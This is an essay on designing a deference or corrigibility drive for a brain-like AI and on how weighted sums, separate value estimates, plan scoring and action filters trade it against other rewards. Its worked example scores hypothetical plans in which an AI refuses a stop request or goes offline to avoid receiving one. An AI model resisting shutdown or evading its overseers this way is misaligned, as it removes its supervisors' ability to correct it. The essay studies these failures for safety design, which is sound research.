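# Combining a deference drive with task, curiosity and social rewards in a brain-like AI

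## The four drives and the choice they compete over

A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and plans as the human brain does. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has written a long series on how such a system might work and how it might go wrong. He argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that the AGI's source code would have a slot for a reward function, the fixed code that scores what the AI does, and that programmers could put whatever they liked in that slot.

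The designers of a brain-like AI would probably reward it for finishing assigned work. They would probably also reward it for learning new things, which would help a young system explore, and for pleasing people, which might make it considerate. A cautious team would add a fourth reward for accepting human correction, such as stopping on request or letting its programmers change it. These rewards will eventually favor different actions, so the system needs a rule for choosing one action based on all four scores.

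There is no such AI to study, so evidence about that rule has to come from theory, animal brains, experiments on simpler learning systems and today's language models. The basic definitions come from textbooks and theory, and the description of the brain comes partly from animal experiments.

### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number for the results, and shifts toward actions that bring a higher total. The reward function is the code that produces the number, and it is usually short. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a board-game program that earns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With the two numbers swapped, the same training would produce a program that is very good at losing.

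A reward function scores what has just happened. That is not enough for an agent deciding what to do next, because a step that earns nothing now may lead to a great deal later. An AI running a chemistry experiment might spend a morning calibrating instruments for no reward at all, and the morning would still be well spent. Most reinforcement learning systems therefore learn a value function as well. In Sutton and Barto's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the standard textbook on the subject, the value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect to accumulate from that state onward:

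$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots \mid s\,]$$

Here $s$ is the present situation, $r_1, r_2, \dots$ are the rewards that follow it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes. Many systems give later rewards slightly less weight. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) makes the same distinction between immediate and long-run performance. Reward is primary because without it there would be nothing to predict, but Sutton and Barto stress that agents choose based on value. The environment provides rewards directly, while the agent has to keep estimating values from its own experience.

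An agent that plans also needs a model, something that predicts what each action would lead to. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a simple procedure called forward search. The agent considers every sequence of actions up to some depth $d$ and adds up the reward it predicts along each path. It cannot look ahead forever, so it uses the value function to stand in for everything after the last imagined step:

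$$\text{score of a path} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_d + V(s_d)$$

It then takes the first action on the best path. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, plans in a related way but also learns its model. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, one learned function in MuZero predicts the next state and its reward, and another suggests which moves to explore and estimates the value of the position at the end of a path. This makes the search much more efficient than playing out each line blindly. The rewards and values in such a search are all predictions, and the real reward function is applied only after the AI has acted.

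The forecast and the reward can therefore differ. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of addictive drugs. The brain's reward function would score taking the drug as good, yet many people avoid it because they do not want to become addicts. They choose based on their learned valuation of the drug. Some people even change the reward itself, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram. This is admirable in a person, but it is less comforting to a programmer that an AI might plan to edit its own reward function, because errors in a learned value function can do damage before any reward arrives to correct them.

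### A learning part and a steering part

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a version of this machinery. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026) he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that does not. The learning part, which takes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume, is mainly cortex, along with the hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is close to noise early in life, and experience then shapes it. The rest, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs mostly on instructions from the genome. Byrnes calls it the Steering Subsystem because it sends the learning part its rewards, though it also runs reflexes. In his deliberately crude example, humans and squirrels have roughly similar learning algorithms but end up wanting different things because a human brainstem rewards high status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts.

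An innate drive, as the term is used here, is one component of the reward function. A goal, such as getting out of debt, is different because a person forms it from innate drives together with everything they have learned about money. The steering part has no concept of money or of a colleague, so it is hard to see how it could reward anything to do with either. Byrnes's answer, set out in an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, is that learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, connect the learning part to the steering part. Each one uses activity in the learning part to predict a particular signal that the steering part is about to produce, such as the one for crying. Over time, the thought of embarrassing oneself in front of an admired scientist can come to trigger an innate response that evolved long before scientists existed.

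A reward for deference faces the same difficulty, because fixed code has no ready-made concept of a supervisor. Byrnes lists a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants as one engineers might like to install, but says no one knows how to implement it.

The theory has some experimental support, although the *Asterisk* essay calls it "far from validated in its details". Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect a dense set of species-specific instructions if Byrnes is right. In songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches the tutor's song, and these error signals diminish when the bird sings to a mate. So in at least one animal, reward depends on a comparison made inside its own brain and on the social setting.

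Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby to reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. He also grants that whether the brain does reinforcement learning depends partly on how broadly one defines the term. But the problem of combining drives arises for any AI that has fixed reward code and a learned planner, however the cortex works.

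Today's language models fit this description less well. Byrnes attributes their abilities overwhelmingly to imitation learning, and he warns against using their behavior to predict that of a brain-like AGI. But one of his main arguments about reward is that an AI will learn to misbehave where its reward function cannot detect it, and he thinks this would apply equally to language models whose competence came mostly from reinforcement learning.

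### What deference has to cover

A corrigible AI lets its supervisors correct it, modify it or shut it down, and does not try to bring these interventions about. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion and explained why a goal-seeking agent would lack this property by default. An agent that maximizes some measure $U$ can usually get more $U$ by staying switched on and continuing to maximize it, so it has a reason to resist both shutdown and changes to its goal. This is true even if the agent understands that its programmers intended a different goal, because switching to that goal scores poorly on $U$.

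To make the problem tractable, Soares and colleagues reduced it to an AI with a shutdown button. They set five requirements:

1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. Any sub-agents or successors it builds also obey shutdown commands.
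5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The third requirement limits how large the payoff for shutting down can be. If the programmers, worried about resistance, make it very large, the AI does best by getting itself shut down. Soares and colleagues point out that if the AI cannot reach the button, it might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it. The second requirement limits how small the payoff can be, because too small a payoff gives the AI a reason to keep people away from the button.

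Soares and colleagues also doubted that adding safety terms to an existing goal would work. They thought an AI penalized for deception would still have its original reason to deceive, and so would have an incentive to look for some unusual way of misleading people that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compared adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. A deference drive is open to the same objection, because it is combined with other rewards that may favor resisting correction.

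In 2015 they knew of no design that met all five requirements. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, judges that existing proposals meet them only partially and offers a new one that scores deference separately from the task. In the basic version, the AI can disable the off switch and act, wait for a human to approve the action, or switch itself off. Waiting earns +1 on the deference score and either of the other options earns −1, so the score does not favor an AI that shuts itself down unasked. Another score depends on whether the off switch still works.

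### The drives, the rules and the pressure on them

The deference drive is a built-in reward meant to make an AI corrigible. The AI gets task reward for completing assigned work and curiosity reward for learning something new. Byrnes thinks an AI that starts out knowing nothing would need curiosity reward early in training but could probably do without it later, once it has learned that finding things out is useful. Social reward comes from people's happiness or approval, and Byrnes treats these as two drives, Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

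A combination rule turns the scores from several drives into one choice. A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed number and adds the results. Strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, ranks the drives and compares options on the highest one first, so lower drives only break ties. A veto removes an option whatever its other scores, and a gate counts one drive's reward only while some condition holds. In 2021, Byrnes sketched an AI that rates each plan both on its goal and on whether humans remain in control, but left the combination rule open.

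Whichever rule the designers choose has to keep working under optimization pressure, which is how hard training and planning push toward high scores. More training gives the AI more chances to discover what earns reward. A wider search covers more plans, including odd ones the designers never thought of. With a longer horizon, the gains from continuing can add up over weeks rather than minutes, and larger task rewards directly increase what the AI loses by stopping. A conflict case is a situation in which the AI loses reward from its other drives if it defers. Erosion is a drop in how often the AI defers in conflict cases as optimization pressure rises.

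### The interrupted experiment

In this example, an AI is halfway through a laboratory experiment when its supervisor decides that it should stop. The AI has three plans. Under STOP, it halts when the request comes. Under CONTINUE, it receives the request, refuses it and finishes the experiment. Under EVADE, it goes offline before the request arrives and finishes the experiment. Each plan has an invented score for each drive.

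| Plan | Task | Curiosity | Social | Deference (as measured) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| STOP | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| CONTINUE | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| EVADE | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

STOP earns some task reward for the half already done. CONTINUE earns the full 10 task points, plus 2 points for what the AI learns from the result and 1 for pleasing the people who were waiting for it. EVADE produces the same result but earns one task point less, because working without a connection is inconvenient.

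EVADE's row shows a 1 for deference because the reward code checks only whether the AI refused a request, and no request got through. EVADE clearly fails by the standard of Soares and colleagues, since the AI has prevented its supervisor from pressing the button. Byrnes describes the same gap in the case of lying. A programmer may want to penalize lies, but the penalty applies only when the code detects one, so in practice it penalizes getting caught. Nayebi's separate score for the off switch is aimed at plans like EVADE, and it would lower EVADE's rating as long as the AI's own model reflected that the supervisor could no longer reach the AI.

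In the table, EVADE ties with STOP on deference and scores higher in every other column, while CONTINUE has the highest task score of the three. The supervisor wants the AI to choose STOP. A rule that achieved this by giving the AI a reason to provoke stop requests would break the third requirement. Which rule, if any, would lead the AI to choose STOP, and would the AI still choose it after more training, with a wider search, or with ten times the task reward?

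## Where in the system the drives are combined

A designer can combine the four drives at several points between reward and action. The earliest is the reward function, where the code adds up the rewards as they arrive and the AI learns to predict the total. The AI could instead learn a separate forecast for each drive and combine the forecasts when it chooses an action. It could also score whole plans against concepts it has learned, such as people staying in control. Finally, a filter could check each action before the AI takes it.

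Where the drives are combined matters because information is lost as signals pass through the system, and a rule that is easy to apply at one point may be impossible to apply at another. The evidence is mostly theory and small simulations, along with experiments on how mice choose between competing needs.

### Adding the rewards first

The simplest design takes a weighted sum of the rewards at every moment $t$:

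$$r_t = w_{T}\,r_{T,t} + w_{C}\,r_{C,t} + w_{S}\,r_{S,t} + w_{D}\,r_{D,t}$$

The task, curiosity, social and deference rewards are combined into one total, and the AI learns a single value function for it. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) describes turning several objectives into one number as the standard approach in reinforcement learning.

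In the interrupted experiment, with every weight set to 1, STOP earns 5 and both CONTINUE and EVADE earn 13. After training, the value function would store only these totals. CONTINUE and EVADE would look equally good, although CONTINUE refuses a request outright and EVADE gets the full score for deference. Doubling the weight on deference would give STOP 6, CONTINUE 13 and EVADE 14, but the designers could not calculate this without the separate scores, which the AI never stored. They would also need those scores to compare plans on deference first. To make either change, they would have to rewrite the reward code and let the AI relearn its values.

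Planning reduces the problem a little, because an AI that searches ahead could predict the four rewards separately for each step it imagines. But it would still have only the single learned number for rewards beyond the last imagined step, and these may be most of the reward in a project that runs for weeks.

One advantage of combining the drives early is that the reward code can use everything that happened in a given moment. For example, if the designers want task reward to count only when the AI has obeyed its supervisor, the code can set the task reward to zero when the AI refused. This gets harder once the AI has averaged its experiences.

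### A separate estimate for each drive

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent out of subagents that each have their own reward function. Each subagent learns its own Q-values, where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward of type $i$ to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A central arbitrator adds these up and takes the action with the highest sum:

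$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_i Q_i(s,a)$$

Russell and Zimdars found it better for each subagent to report a value for every action than to recommend one action. A recommendation leaves out how much worse the alternatives are. In the interrupted experiment, the task subagent would recommend CONTINUE, and the arbitrator would not receive the information that EVADE loses one task point while STOP loses six.

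*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* presents a version in which each subagent can have its own description of the situation and its own discount factor, which controls how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. Only the set of available actions must be the same for all subagents, because they share one body.

If the subagents do share a discount factor $\gamma$ and all predict the same future behavior, adding their estimates gives the same result as estimating the sum:

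$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i r_{i,t}\Big]$$

So if designers only want to add the drives together, the system makes the same choices whether or not they keep the drives separate. Separation is useful when the arbitrator uses the numbers differently, such as by comparing deference first, or when a person wants to read the deference forecast on its own.

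The condition about future behavior is easy to break, and whether it holds depends on how the subagents learn. Russell and Zimdars compared two standard algorithms. Sarsa moves the estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ toward

$$r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is the action the whole agent actually takes there. Q-learning moves it toward

$$r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

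which uses whichever next action would be best for that one subagent. Russell and Zimdars found that the agent as a whole learns the best possible behavior if its subagents use Sarsa, and falls short of it if they use Q-learning.

This could matter a lot for deference. Suppose the AI is deciding whether to start another long stage of its experiment when a stop request is likely soon. A deference estimate trained by Q-learning would rate starting the stage as harmless, because the formula assumes that the AI will then act as deferentially as possible and stop when asked. In practice, the other drives may outweigh deference when the request comes. A Sarsa estimate would be lower because it would include the refusals that actually followed in training, and the arbitrator could take this into account before the conflict arose.

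But a Sarsa estimate applies only to an agent with one particular combination rule. If the designers change the weights, or switch from adding to strict priority, the AI will behave differently and its old estimates will be partly out of date. The designers can change the rule quickly, but the AI will then need time to relearn some of its estimates.

#### An experiment with four needs

Dulberg and colleagues compared a single learner with a set of separate learners in a small simulated grid containing four resources, each concentrated in a different area. The agent had four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration, and each resource topped up one of them. Every level started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 at each step. The agent saw its own levels and the 3-by-3 patch of grid around it, and it had 30,000 steps to learn, without restarts.

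One version of the agent had a single neural network, which learned from a combined reward. The other had four networks, one for each need, and chose its moves by adding up their Q-values. Both versions had about 1.09 million trainable parameters.

The modular agent reached stable levels first and needed almost no deliberate exploration. Learning agents usually begin by acting at random and gradually do so less. A longer random phase helped the single-network agent, but the modular agent matched or beat the best single-network agents with a random phase of only one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the needs replaces random exploration, because whichever need is in control leads the agent to places the other networks would not have chosen, and those networks learn from what happens there.

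Halfway through another set of runs, the researchers fixed one level at 20, which neither agent had encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady. The single-network agent's levels were badly disturbed and did not clearly recover.

The single-network agent's trouble may owe something to its reward formula. Its reward was the fall, from one step to the next, in

$$D = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i d_i^4}$$

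where $d_i$ is the distance of level $i$ from its target. A level stuck at 20 is 15 away from its target, and $15^4$ is 50,625. Suppose that one other level is off by 1. Correcting it would normally earn a reward of 1, but with the stuck level in the sum it earns about 0.002. In the modular agent, each need had its own reward, so the stuck level left the other three rewards as they were. The experiment therefore compared two reward formulas as well as two places to combine the drives. A plain weighted sum would not have this particular weakness, but anyone tempted by a more elaborate formula should check what one faulty sensor would do to the rest of it.

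A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found that modular agents also coped well as the number of conflicting needs grew. This is good evidence that separate estimates can help an agent learn, but much weaker evidence about deference. In the 2022 experiment all four needs had the same target, and the agent could satisfy them by taking turns. It never had to put one need permanently ahead of the others. The discount factor was 0.5, so a reward ten steps away counted for about a thousandth of an immediate one. The modular agent also used Q-learning, the algorithm that Russell and Zimdars had found inadequate, and the short horizon may have hidden the problem.

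#### What the averages leave out

Separate estimates keep the drives apart but don't record which rewards occurred together. Suppose a plan earns 10 task points half the time and 0 otherwise, and the AI defers half the time. The estimates are 5 for task and 0.5 for deference, whether the AI earned its task points in the runs where it deferred or in the runs where it refused. If task reward is supposed to count only when the AI defers, the plan should average 5 task points in the first case and 0 in the second. A designer who wants this kind of gate has to build it into the reward code or have the AI predict the gated reward directly.

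### Scoring whole plans

Separate estimates also reproduce any mistake in the rewards they predict. The reward code in the interrupted experiment gives EVADE the maximum deference reward, so a perfect forecast of that reward would also be the maximum.

Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, sketched an AI that judges the plan itself. In his example, an AI that makes paperclips assesses how well each plan fits the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe" and how well it fits the concept "the humans will remain in control". The AI then combines the two assessments, by a weighted average or something more complicated, and picks a plan that does well on both.

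An AI could judge the paperclip concept by looking only at how the world ends up, but to judge whether humans remain in control, it would have to look at the whole course of the plan. An AI that cared only about whether humans *ended up* in control could disempower them now and hand power back much later.

Byrnes was responding to the view, which he associates with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that powerful AIs will care only about future states of the world. One argument for this view is that a diner who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another, until they have the original pizza again, seems to be wasting money by their own standards. Byrnes pointed out that this follows only if the diner cares about which pizza they end up with. A diner who enjoys making the waiter run back and forth hasn't wasted the money. So an agent can care about what happens along the way without being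 irrational, and in his view an AI could do so and still plan, invent and debug its own code.

In the interrupted experiment, this approach is attractive because an AI that understands human control well would give EVADE a lower score as soon as it thought of it, even if the reward code never detected a refusal. Byrnes similarly argued that an AI would reject a plan to modify itself to become incorrigible, or to build an incorrigible successor, because the plan would score very poorly on control. He granted that this does not cover an AI that does either by accident.

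He was less sure how the AI would learn the concept and what would happen in strange situations where the concept breaks down. The AI might notice that a plan led to such a situation and then subtract points or ask a person, but he said this did not resolve the problem. He also accepted that an AI that cared only about paperclips would make more of them.

#### The objections

The post drew some sharp criticism. One commenter pointed out that earlier researchers had already considered preferences about more than future states. In their 2015 work on the shutdown button, Soares and colleagues scored the entire history of their example, which consisted of an AI's first action, what it then observed and its second action. Byrnes conceded that he should have read one of the earlier papers, but he still thought that Yudkowsky and Soares, in their informal discussions, expected powerful AIs to care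 only about the long term.

Another commenter called the proposal "way too abstract" and told Byrnes to express it mathematically. The commenter said Byrnes should be able to invent a toy environment, define "the humans remain in control" as a function within it, and show that the AI behaves well when it maximizes the combined score. According to the commenter, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much of the early work on corrigibility, had tried harder and more concretely and had not succeeded. The commenter's best guess was that Byrnes was underestimating the difficulty.

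The same commenter suspected that a concrete version, such as multiplying a task score by a control score, would favor plans nobody wanted. For example, if the task score has no upper limit, a plan that produces a thousand times as many paperclips as another plan, with a hundredth of the human control, gets ten times the combined score.

Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalize the way people match plans to fuzzy concepts that extend over time. "Going to the football game", for example, covers what a person does now, what they expect to happen later and a lot of context, and he had no equation for it. He said he wrote the post to rebut the claim that this line of research is fundamentally doomed, not to offer a plan that would work, and that he had since become somewhat more skeptical of the direction.

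Another objection is about what control means. Supervisors are in control if the AI *would* stop when they wanted it to, even if they never ask. But an AI that merely prefers to shut down whenever someone presses the off switch has a reason to influence whether anyone presses it. Byrnes replied that the concept he had in mind would involve causality and counterfactuals.

His limited defense seems fair, since an idea can be sound before anyone has formalized it. The commenter is also right to make that demand of a design. No one has yet written down the control score, or trained and tested one, so it is hard to say how it would rate EVADE, let alone the odder plans that a wider search would find. The design also moves the judgment about deference from fixed code to concepts the AI has learned, which gives programmers less influence over what the score measures.

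### Filtering the action

A filter checks each action after the AI has chosen it and before the AI carries it out, and blocks the action if it breaks a rule. The designers can change the rule without retraining anything, and they do not need to know what the AI values.

By this stage, though, the filter has no access to most of the plan. For EVADE, it receives only a command to disconnect from the network, without the AI's reason for disconnecting or its prediction that a stop request was coming. A rule against refusing requests would block CONTINUE but allow EVADE, which is the same error as in the reward code. A rule against disconnecting would block EVADE, but also many harmless actions.

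A filter also leaves the AI's values unchanged. With CONTINUE blocked, the AI still expects to gain by finishing the experiment, and EVADE offers nearly as much task reward. The commenter who asked Byrnes for mathematics thought that powerful enough optimization would get around or remove any constraint outside the AI's objective. Soares and colleagues had the same worry about penalties for deception. A filter is therefore a poor substitute for getting the choice right earlier, though it may still stop some bad actions that get through.

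### How mice settle competing needs

Animals also have to turn several drives into one action, and neuroscientists have begun to find out where in the brain this happens. Many of the experiments involve hunger, because researchers know which cells signal it. AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus, are fairly quiet in a well-fed mouse and active in a hungry one. When researchers switch them on with light or a drug, a mouse that has just eaten will eat again. The hypothalamus belongs to what Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, so these cells are a reasonable place to look for a built-in drive.

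The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?*, an overview of this research, reports that switching on the hunger neurons in fed mice sometimes makes hunger take precedence over social needs, fear and thirst. The outcome depends on which drive hunger is competing with.

#### Thirst

Liqun Luo, Ethan Richman and colleagues at Stanford found that mice that were both hungry and thirsty switched back and forth between food and water. Activity across the brain predicted which one a mouse would choose before the researchers offered it either. The team explains this with a mathematical model in which the brain stays in a hungry or a thirsty state until random activity shifts it to the other.

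Neither hunger nor thirst always came first, so the mice do not seem to follow a strict priority. They could also choose differently when offered the same options, which does not look much like a simple weighted sum. Taking turns is a good way to get enough food and water over a day, but it would be a bad way to handle stop requests, because an AI that deferred in most conflicts would still refuse in the rest.

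#### Pain

In 2018, Nicholas Betley's group at the University of Pennsylvania tested how hunger affects pain in mice. They injected a chemical that inflamed one paw and measured how long each mouse licked it. Hungry mice licked less than controls, but hunger didn't change how mice reacted to brief pain from heat or pressure. Activating about 300 hunger neurons that reach the parabrachial nucleus, a relay for pain signals in the brainstem, almost completely stopped the lasting pain from inflammation.

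A weighted sum could produce this pattern if sharp pain carried a very large weight, but the location of the effect favors gating, because hunger seems to turn down the pain signal before it can compete. Later work from the group identified the cells involved, which keep firing for as long as the pain lasts, according to Penn Today. *A parabrachial hub for the prioritization of survival behavior* found that neuropeptide Y, a chemical signal, reaches these cells from several sources and reduces the response to sustained pain.

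Acute pain, in turn, suppresses appetite and reduces the activity of the hunger neurons. In *A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, Phua, Tan and colleagues (2021) activated pain-responsive neurons that connect the parabrachial nucleus to the hypothalamus in mice. The mice ate less often and were less willing to work for food. This mutual influence is evidence against a fixed ranking of hunger and pain.

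#### Fear and illness

Betley's group has not found a single place where hunger shuts off fear. In unpublished work, they exposed mice to a predator's scent and activated varying numbers of hunger neurons. The mice put food first only when many of these neurons were active, and how many it took varied between animals. Betley says that mice with the neurons fully activated "will overcome a lot of fear". In a separate experiment, mice approached a rat, which preys on them, to get food.

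Some gating may occur here too. Henning Fenselau's group in Cologne found that active hunger neurons strengthen hunger signals and weaken anxiety signals in a brain region that regulates emotional responses. Timing also seems to matter. Medical Xpress (2016) describes experiments by Nick Jikomes and colleagues on hunger and threat in which the drive that began first could often prevail. A rule based only on each drive's current strength would not produce that effect.

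Some signals can suppress eating even in hungry animals. Williams College describes a study in which mice that had gone without food, or whose hunger neurons the researchers had activated, ate despite receiving two hormones that suppress appetite and a salt that upsets the stomach. Their hunger did not overcome the effect of a bacterial cell-wall component that causes inflammation. The experiment doesn't establish that this signal always overrides hunger, because it covers only particular doses and levels of hunger, and a stronger drive might have changed the result.

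#### Hunger and the reward signal

The clearest case of gating comes from Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*. They activated the hunger neurons in mice and measured dopamine, a chemical that helps signal reward, in the nucleus accumbens. Activating the neurons did not raise dopamine release when no food was present, but it made the dopamine response to food much larger than usual. The response to cocaine fell, and the response to a plastic tube fell slightly, though the change for the tube was not statistically significant. The paper's discussion section describes the cocaine result more cautiously, as unchanged.

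Part of the mechanism is reduced inhibition of dopamine neurons. In brain slices from mice whose hunger neurons had been active, inhibitory signals reached the dopamine neurons 53% less often (31 cells from 12 mice). The researchers also silenced these neurons for about five minutes around the arrival of food, and the mice ate less over the following half hour. Silencing them ten minutes later made no difference.

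In the design problem, this corresponds to changing the reward before the system learns from it. The same food pellet produces a larger reward signal when the animal is hungry. When the mice first encountered chocolate-flavored pellets, the hunger neurons had only a modest effect on dopamine, but the effect grew once the mice knew the pellets were food. Even for eating, then, hunger's effect on the reward signal seems to depend on something the animal has learned.

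The mouse brain therefore seems to combine its drives in several places. Hunger changes the reward signal for food and reduces lasting pain at a relay, while the choice between food and water depends on the state of the whole brain. Gating describes more of these results than strict priority does, though weighing could explain some of them.

These findings don't establish which design would keep an AI corrigible. Evolution shaped these circuits to keep mice alive, and a starving mouse benefits from being able to override its fear. The same flexibility would be a fault in a deference drive. If enough hunger can send a mouse toward a rat, a deference drive built similarly might give way to a large enough task reward. Hunger also starts from signals about the body's energy stores, and there is no comparable signal for whether a supervisor is still in control.

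Mice are also poor planners compared with this AI. A mouse does not work out how to silence its own pain neurons. People have learned to do something similar with painkillers, and an AI that plans as well as a person might look for a way around a gate in its own reward code.

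## Weighted sums: how large the deference reward must be

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as by far the most popular choice for decision problems with several objectives. Designers need to choose only one weight per drive. The hard part is choosing the weight for deference, because the deference reward has to outweigh whatever the AI could gain by refusing to defer, and that gain can grow with the AI's other rewards and its abilities. Most of the evidence is arithmetic and proof, with some experiments on small simulated agents and language models.

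### The margin

Suppose the task, curiosity and social rewards each have a weight of 1 and deference has a weight of $w$. For any plan $a$, let $D_a$ be its deference score and $G_a$ the sum of its other scores. The AI prefers STOP to plan $a$ when

$$w\,(D_{\text{STOP}} - D_a) > G_a - G_{\text{STOP}}$$

The left side is the extra reward for deferring, and the right side is what the AI would gain from its other drives by not deferring. The margin is the left side minus the right, calculated for the most tempting alternative. The AI defers only while the margin is positive.

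In the interrupted experiment, STOP earns $4 + w$ and CONTINUE earns 13, so $w$ must exceed 9 for STOP to earn more. If all the task rewards tripled, STOP would earn $12 + w$ and CONTINUE 33, so $w$ would have to exceed 21. If they were ten times as large, $w$ would have to exceed 63. With $w$ fixed at 15, STOP therefore earns 6 more than CONTINUE at the original rewards, but 6 less after the task rewards triple.

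EVADE earns $12 + w$, which is 8 more than STOP earns at every weight. Raising $w$ past 1 only switches the AI from CONTINUE to EVADE. Designers who counted refusals would see them disappear and might conclude that the weight was working. If the reward code could recognize EVADE and score it 0, any weight above 9 would be enough to make the AI choose STOP.

The margin also depends on how good the AI is at resisting. Suppose a refusal succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed one earns STOP's task reward but no deference reward. Refusing is then worth $4 + 9p$ on average, so the deference weight only has to exceed $9p$. At a weight of 1, a weak AI could pass every test, then start refusing once its chance of success rose above one in nine. A wider search can also lower the margin by finding a better alternative to stopping, and can raise it only by finding better ways to stop.

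The other drives need not favor resistance, however. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that staying switched on may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set. Whether it helps overall depends on the goals and their weights. If the AI lost 10 points of social reward for refusing a supervisor, CONTINUE would earn only 3 points, and STOP would score higher even without a deference reward.

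### Longer horizons

An AI that works for months has more to lose by stopping than one finishing a single experiment. If it earns a task reward of 1 at each step and has a discount factor of $\gamma$, stopping for good forfeits

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

If the AI pauses for ten steps and then resumes work, it loses only the first ten terms. The last column of the table shows the margin for permanent shutdown if the AI receives a single deference reward of 50.

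| Discount factor | Lost in a ten-step pause | Lost by stopping for good | Margin with a payment of 50 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 100 | −50 |
| 0.999 | 10.0 | 1,000 | −950 |

A deference reward that is more than enough for permanent shutdown at the shortest horizon is far too small at the longest. The reward an AI loses during a short pause hardly changes with the horizon, so pauses are a poor test of whether it will accept permanent shutdown. A designer who tuned the deference reward on ten-step pauses would find that 20 was more than enough at all three discount factors, but an AI with either of the longer horizons would still resist permanent shutdown.

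The designer could instead credit a stopped AI with a reward of slightly more than 1 per step forever. This would keep the margin positive at any discount factor, but the AI would be better off stopped than working.

### Compromises that no weight selects

Even with accurate scores, a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. Suppose an AI has three fixed ways of responding to a stop request. It can ignore the request, which scores 0 for deference and 10 for task; save its data and then stop, which scores 0.8 and 1.5; or stop at once, which scores 1 and 0.

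With a weight of $w$ on deference, ignoring the request earns $10$, saving the data earns $0.8w + 1.5$, and stopping at once earns $w$. Saving the data beats ignoring the request only if $w$ is above about 10.6, and beats stopping at once only if $w$ is below 7.5, so no weight makes it the best policy. At a weight of 10, the totals are 10, 9.5 and 10, and as the weight rises past 10, the AI switches from ignoring the request to stopping at once.

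An AI that can randomize has a better option than saving the data. If it stopped at once 80% of the time and ignored the request otherwise, it would average 0.8 for deference and 2 for task. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Linear weights can miss some of these policies if the agent must act deterministically, but can reach all of them if it may randomize. The solutions to weighted sums lie at the frontier's corner points, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the rest of the frontier as mixtures of these corners.

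This does little to reassure a supervisor, who would surely prefer an AI that always saves its data to one that ignores every fifth request. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) similarly notes that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate.

Qiu and colleagues favor a different rule, Tchebycheff scalarization. For each policy, the AI measures the shortfall from the best available score on each objective and multiplies it by that objective's weight. It then chooses the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With a weight of 20 on deference and 1 on task, the largest weighted shortfalls are 20 for ignoring the request, 8.5 for saving the data and 10 for stopping at once, so the AI saves the data. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives another example, in which linear weighting finds two of three policies and a version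 of this rule finds all three. To apply this rule, the AI needs a separate long-run estimate for each drive.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) also shows that some requirements can't be expressed by any choice of reward numbers. One of its examples has two situations with two possible actions in each. In a deference version, an AI might have a main channel and a backup channel to its supervisor, and be free to close either one for maintenance but not both. Suppose the reward code has access only to the channel the AI is dealing with. If closing either channel is as good as leaving it open, then closing both is just as good as the three acceptable policies, which are closing neither, only the main channel or only the backup. The designer can make closing both the worst option by penalizing each closure, but the AI will then prefer never to do maintenance.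 Giving the reward code access to both channels would solve this particular problem.

### Paying too much

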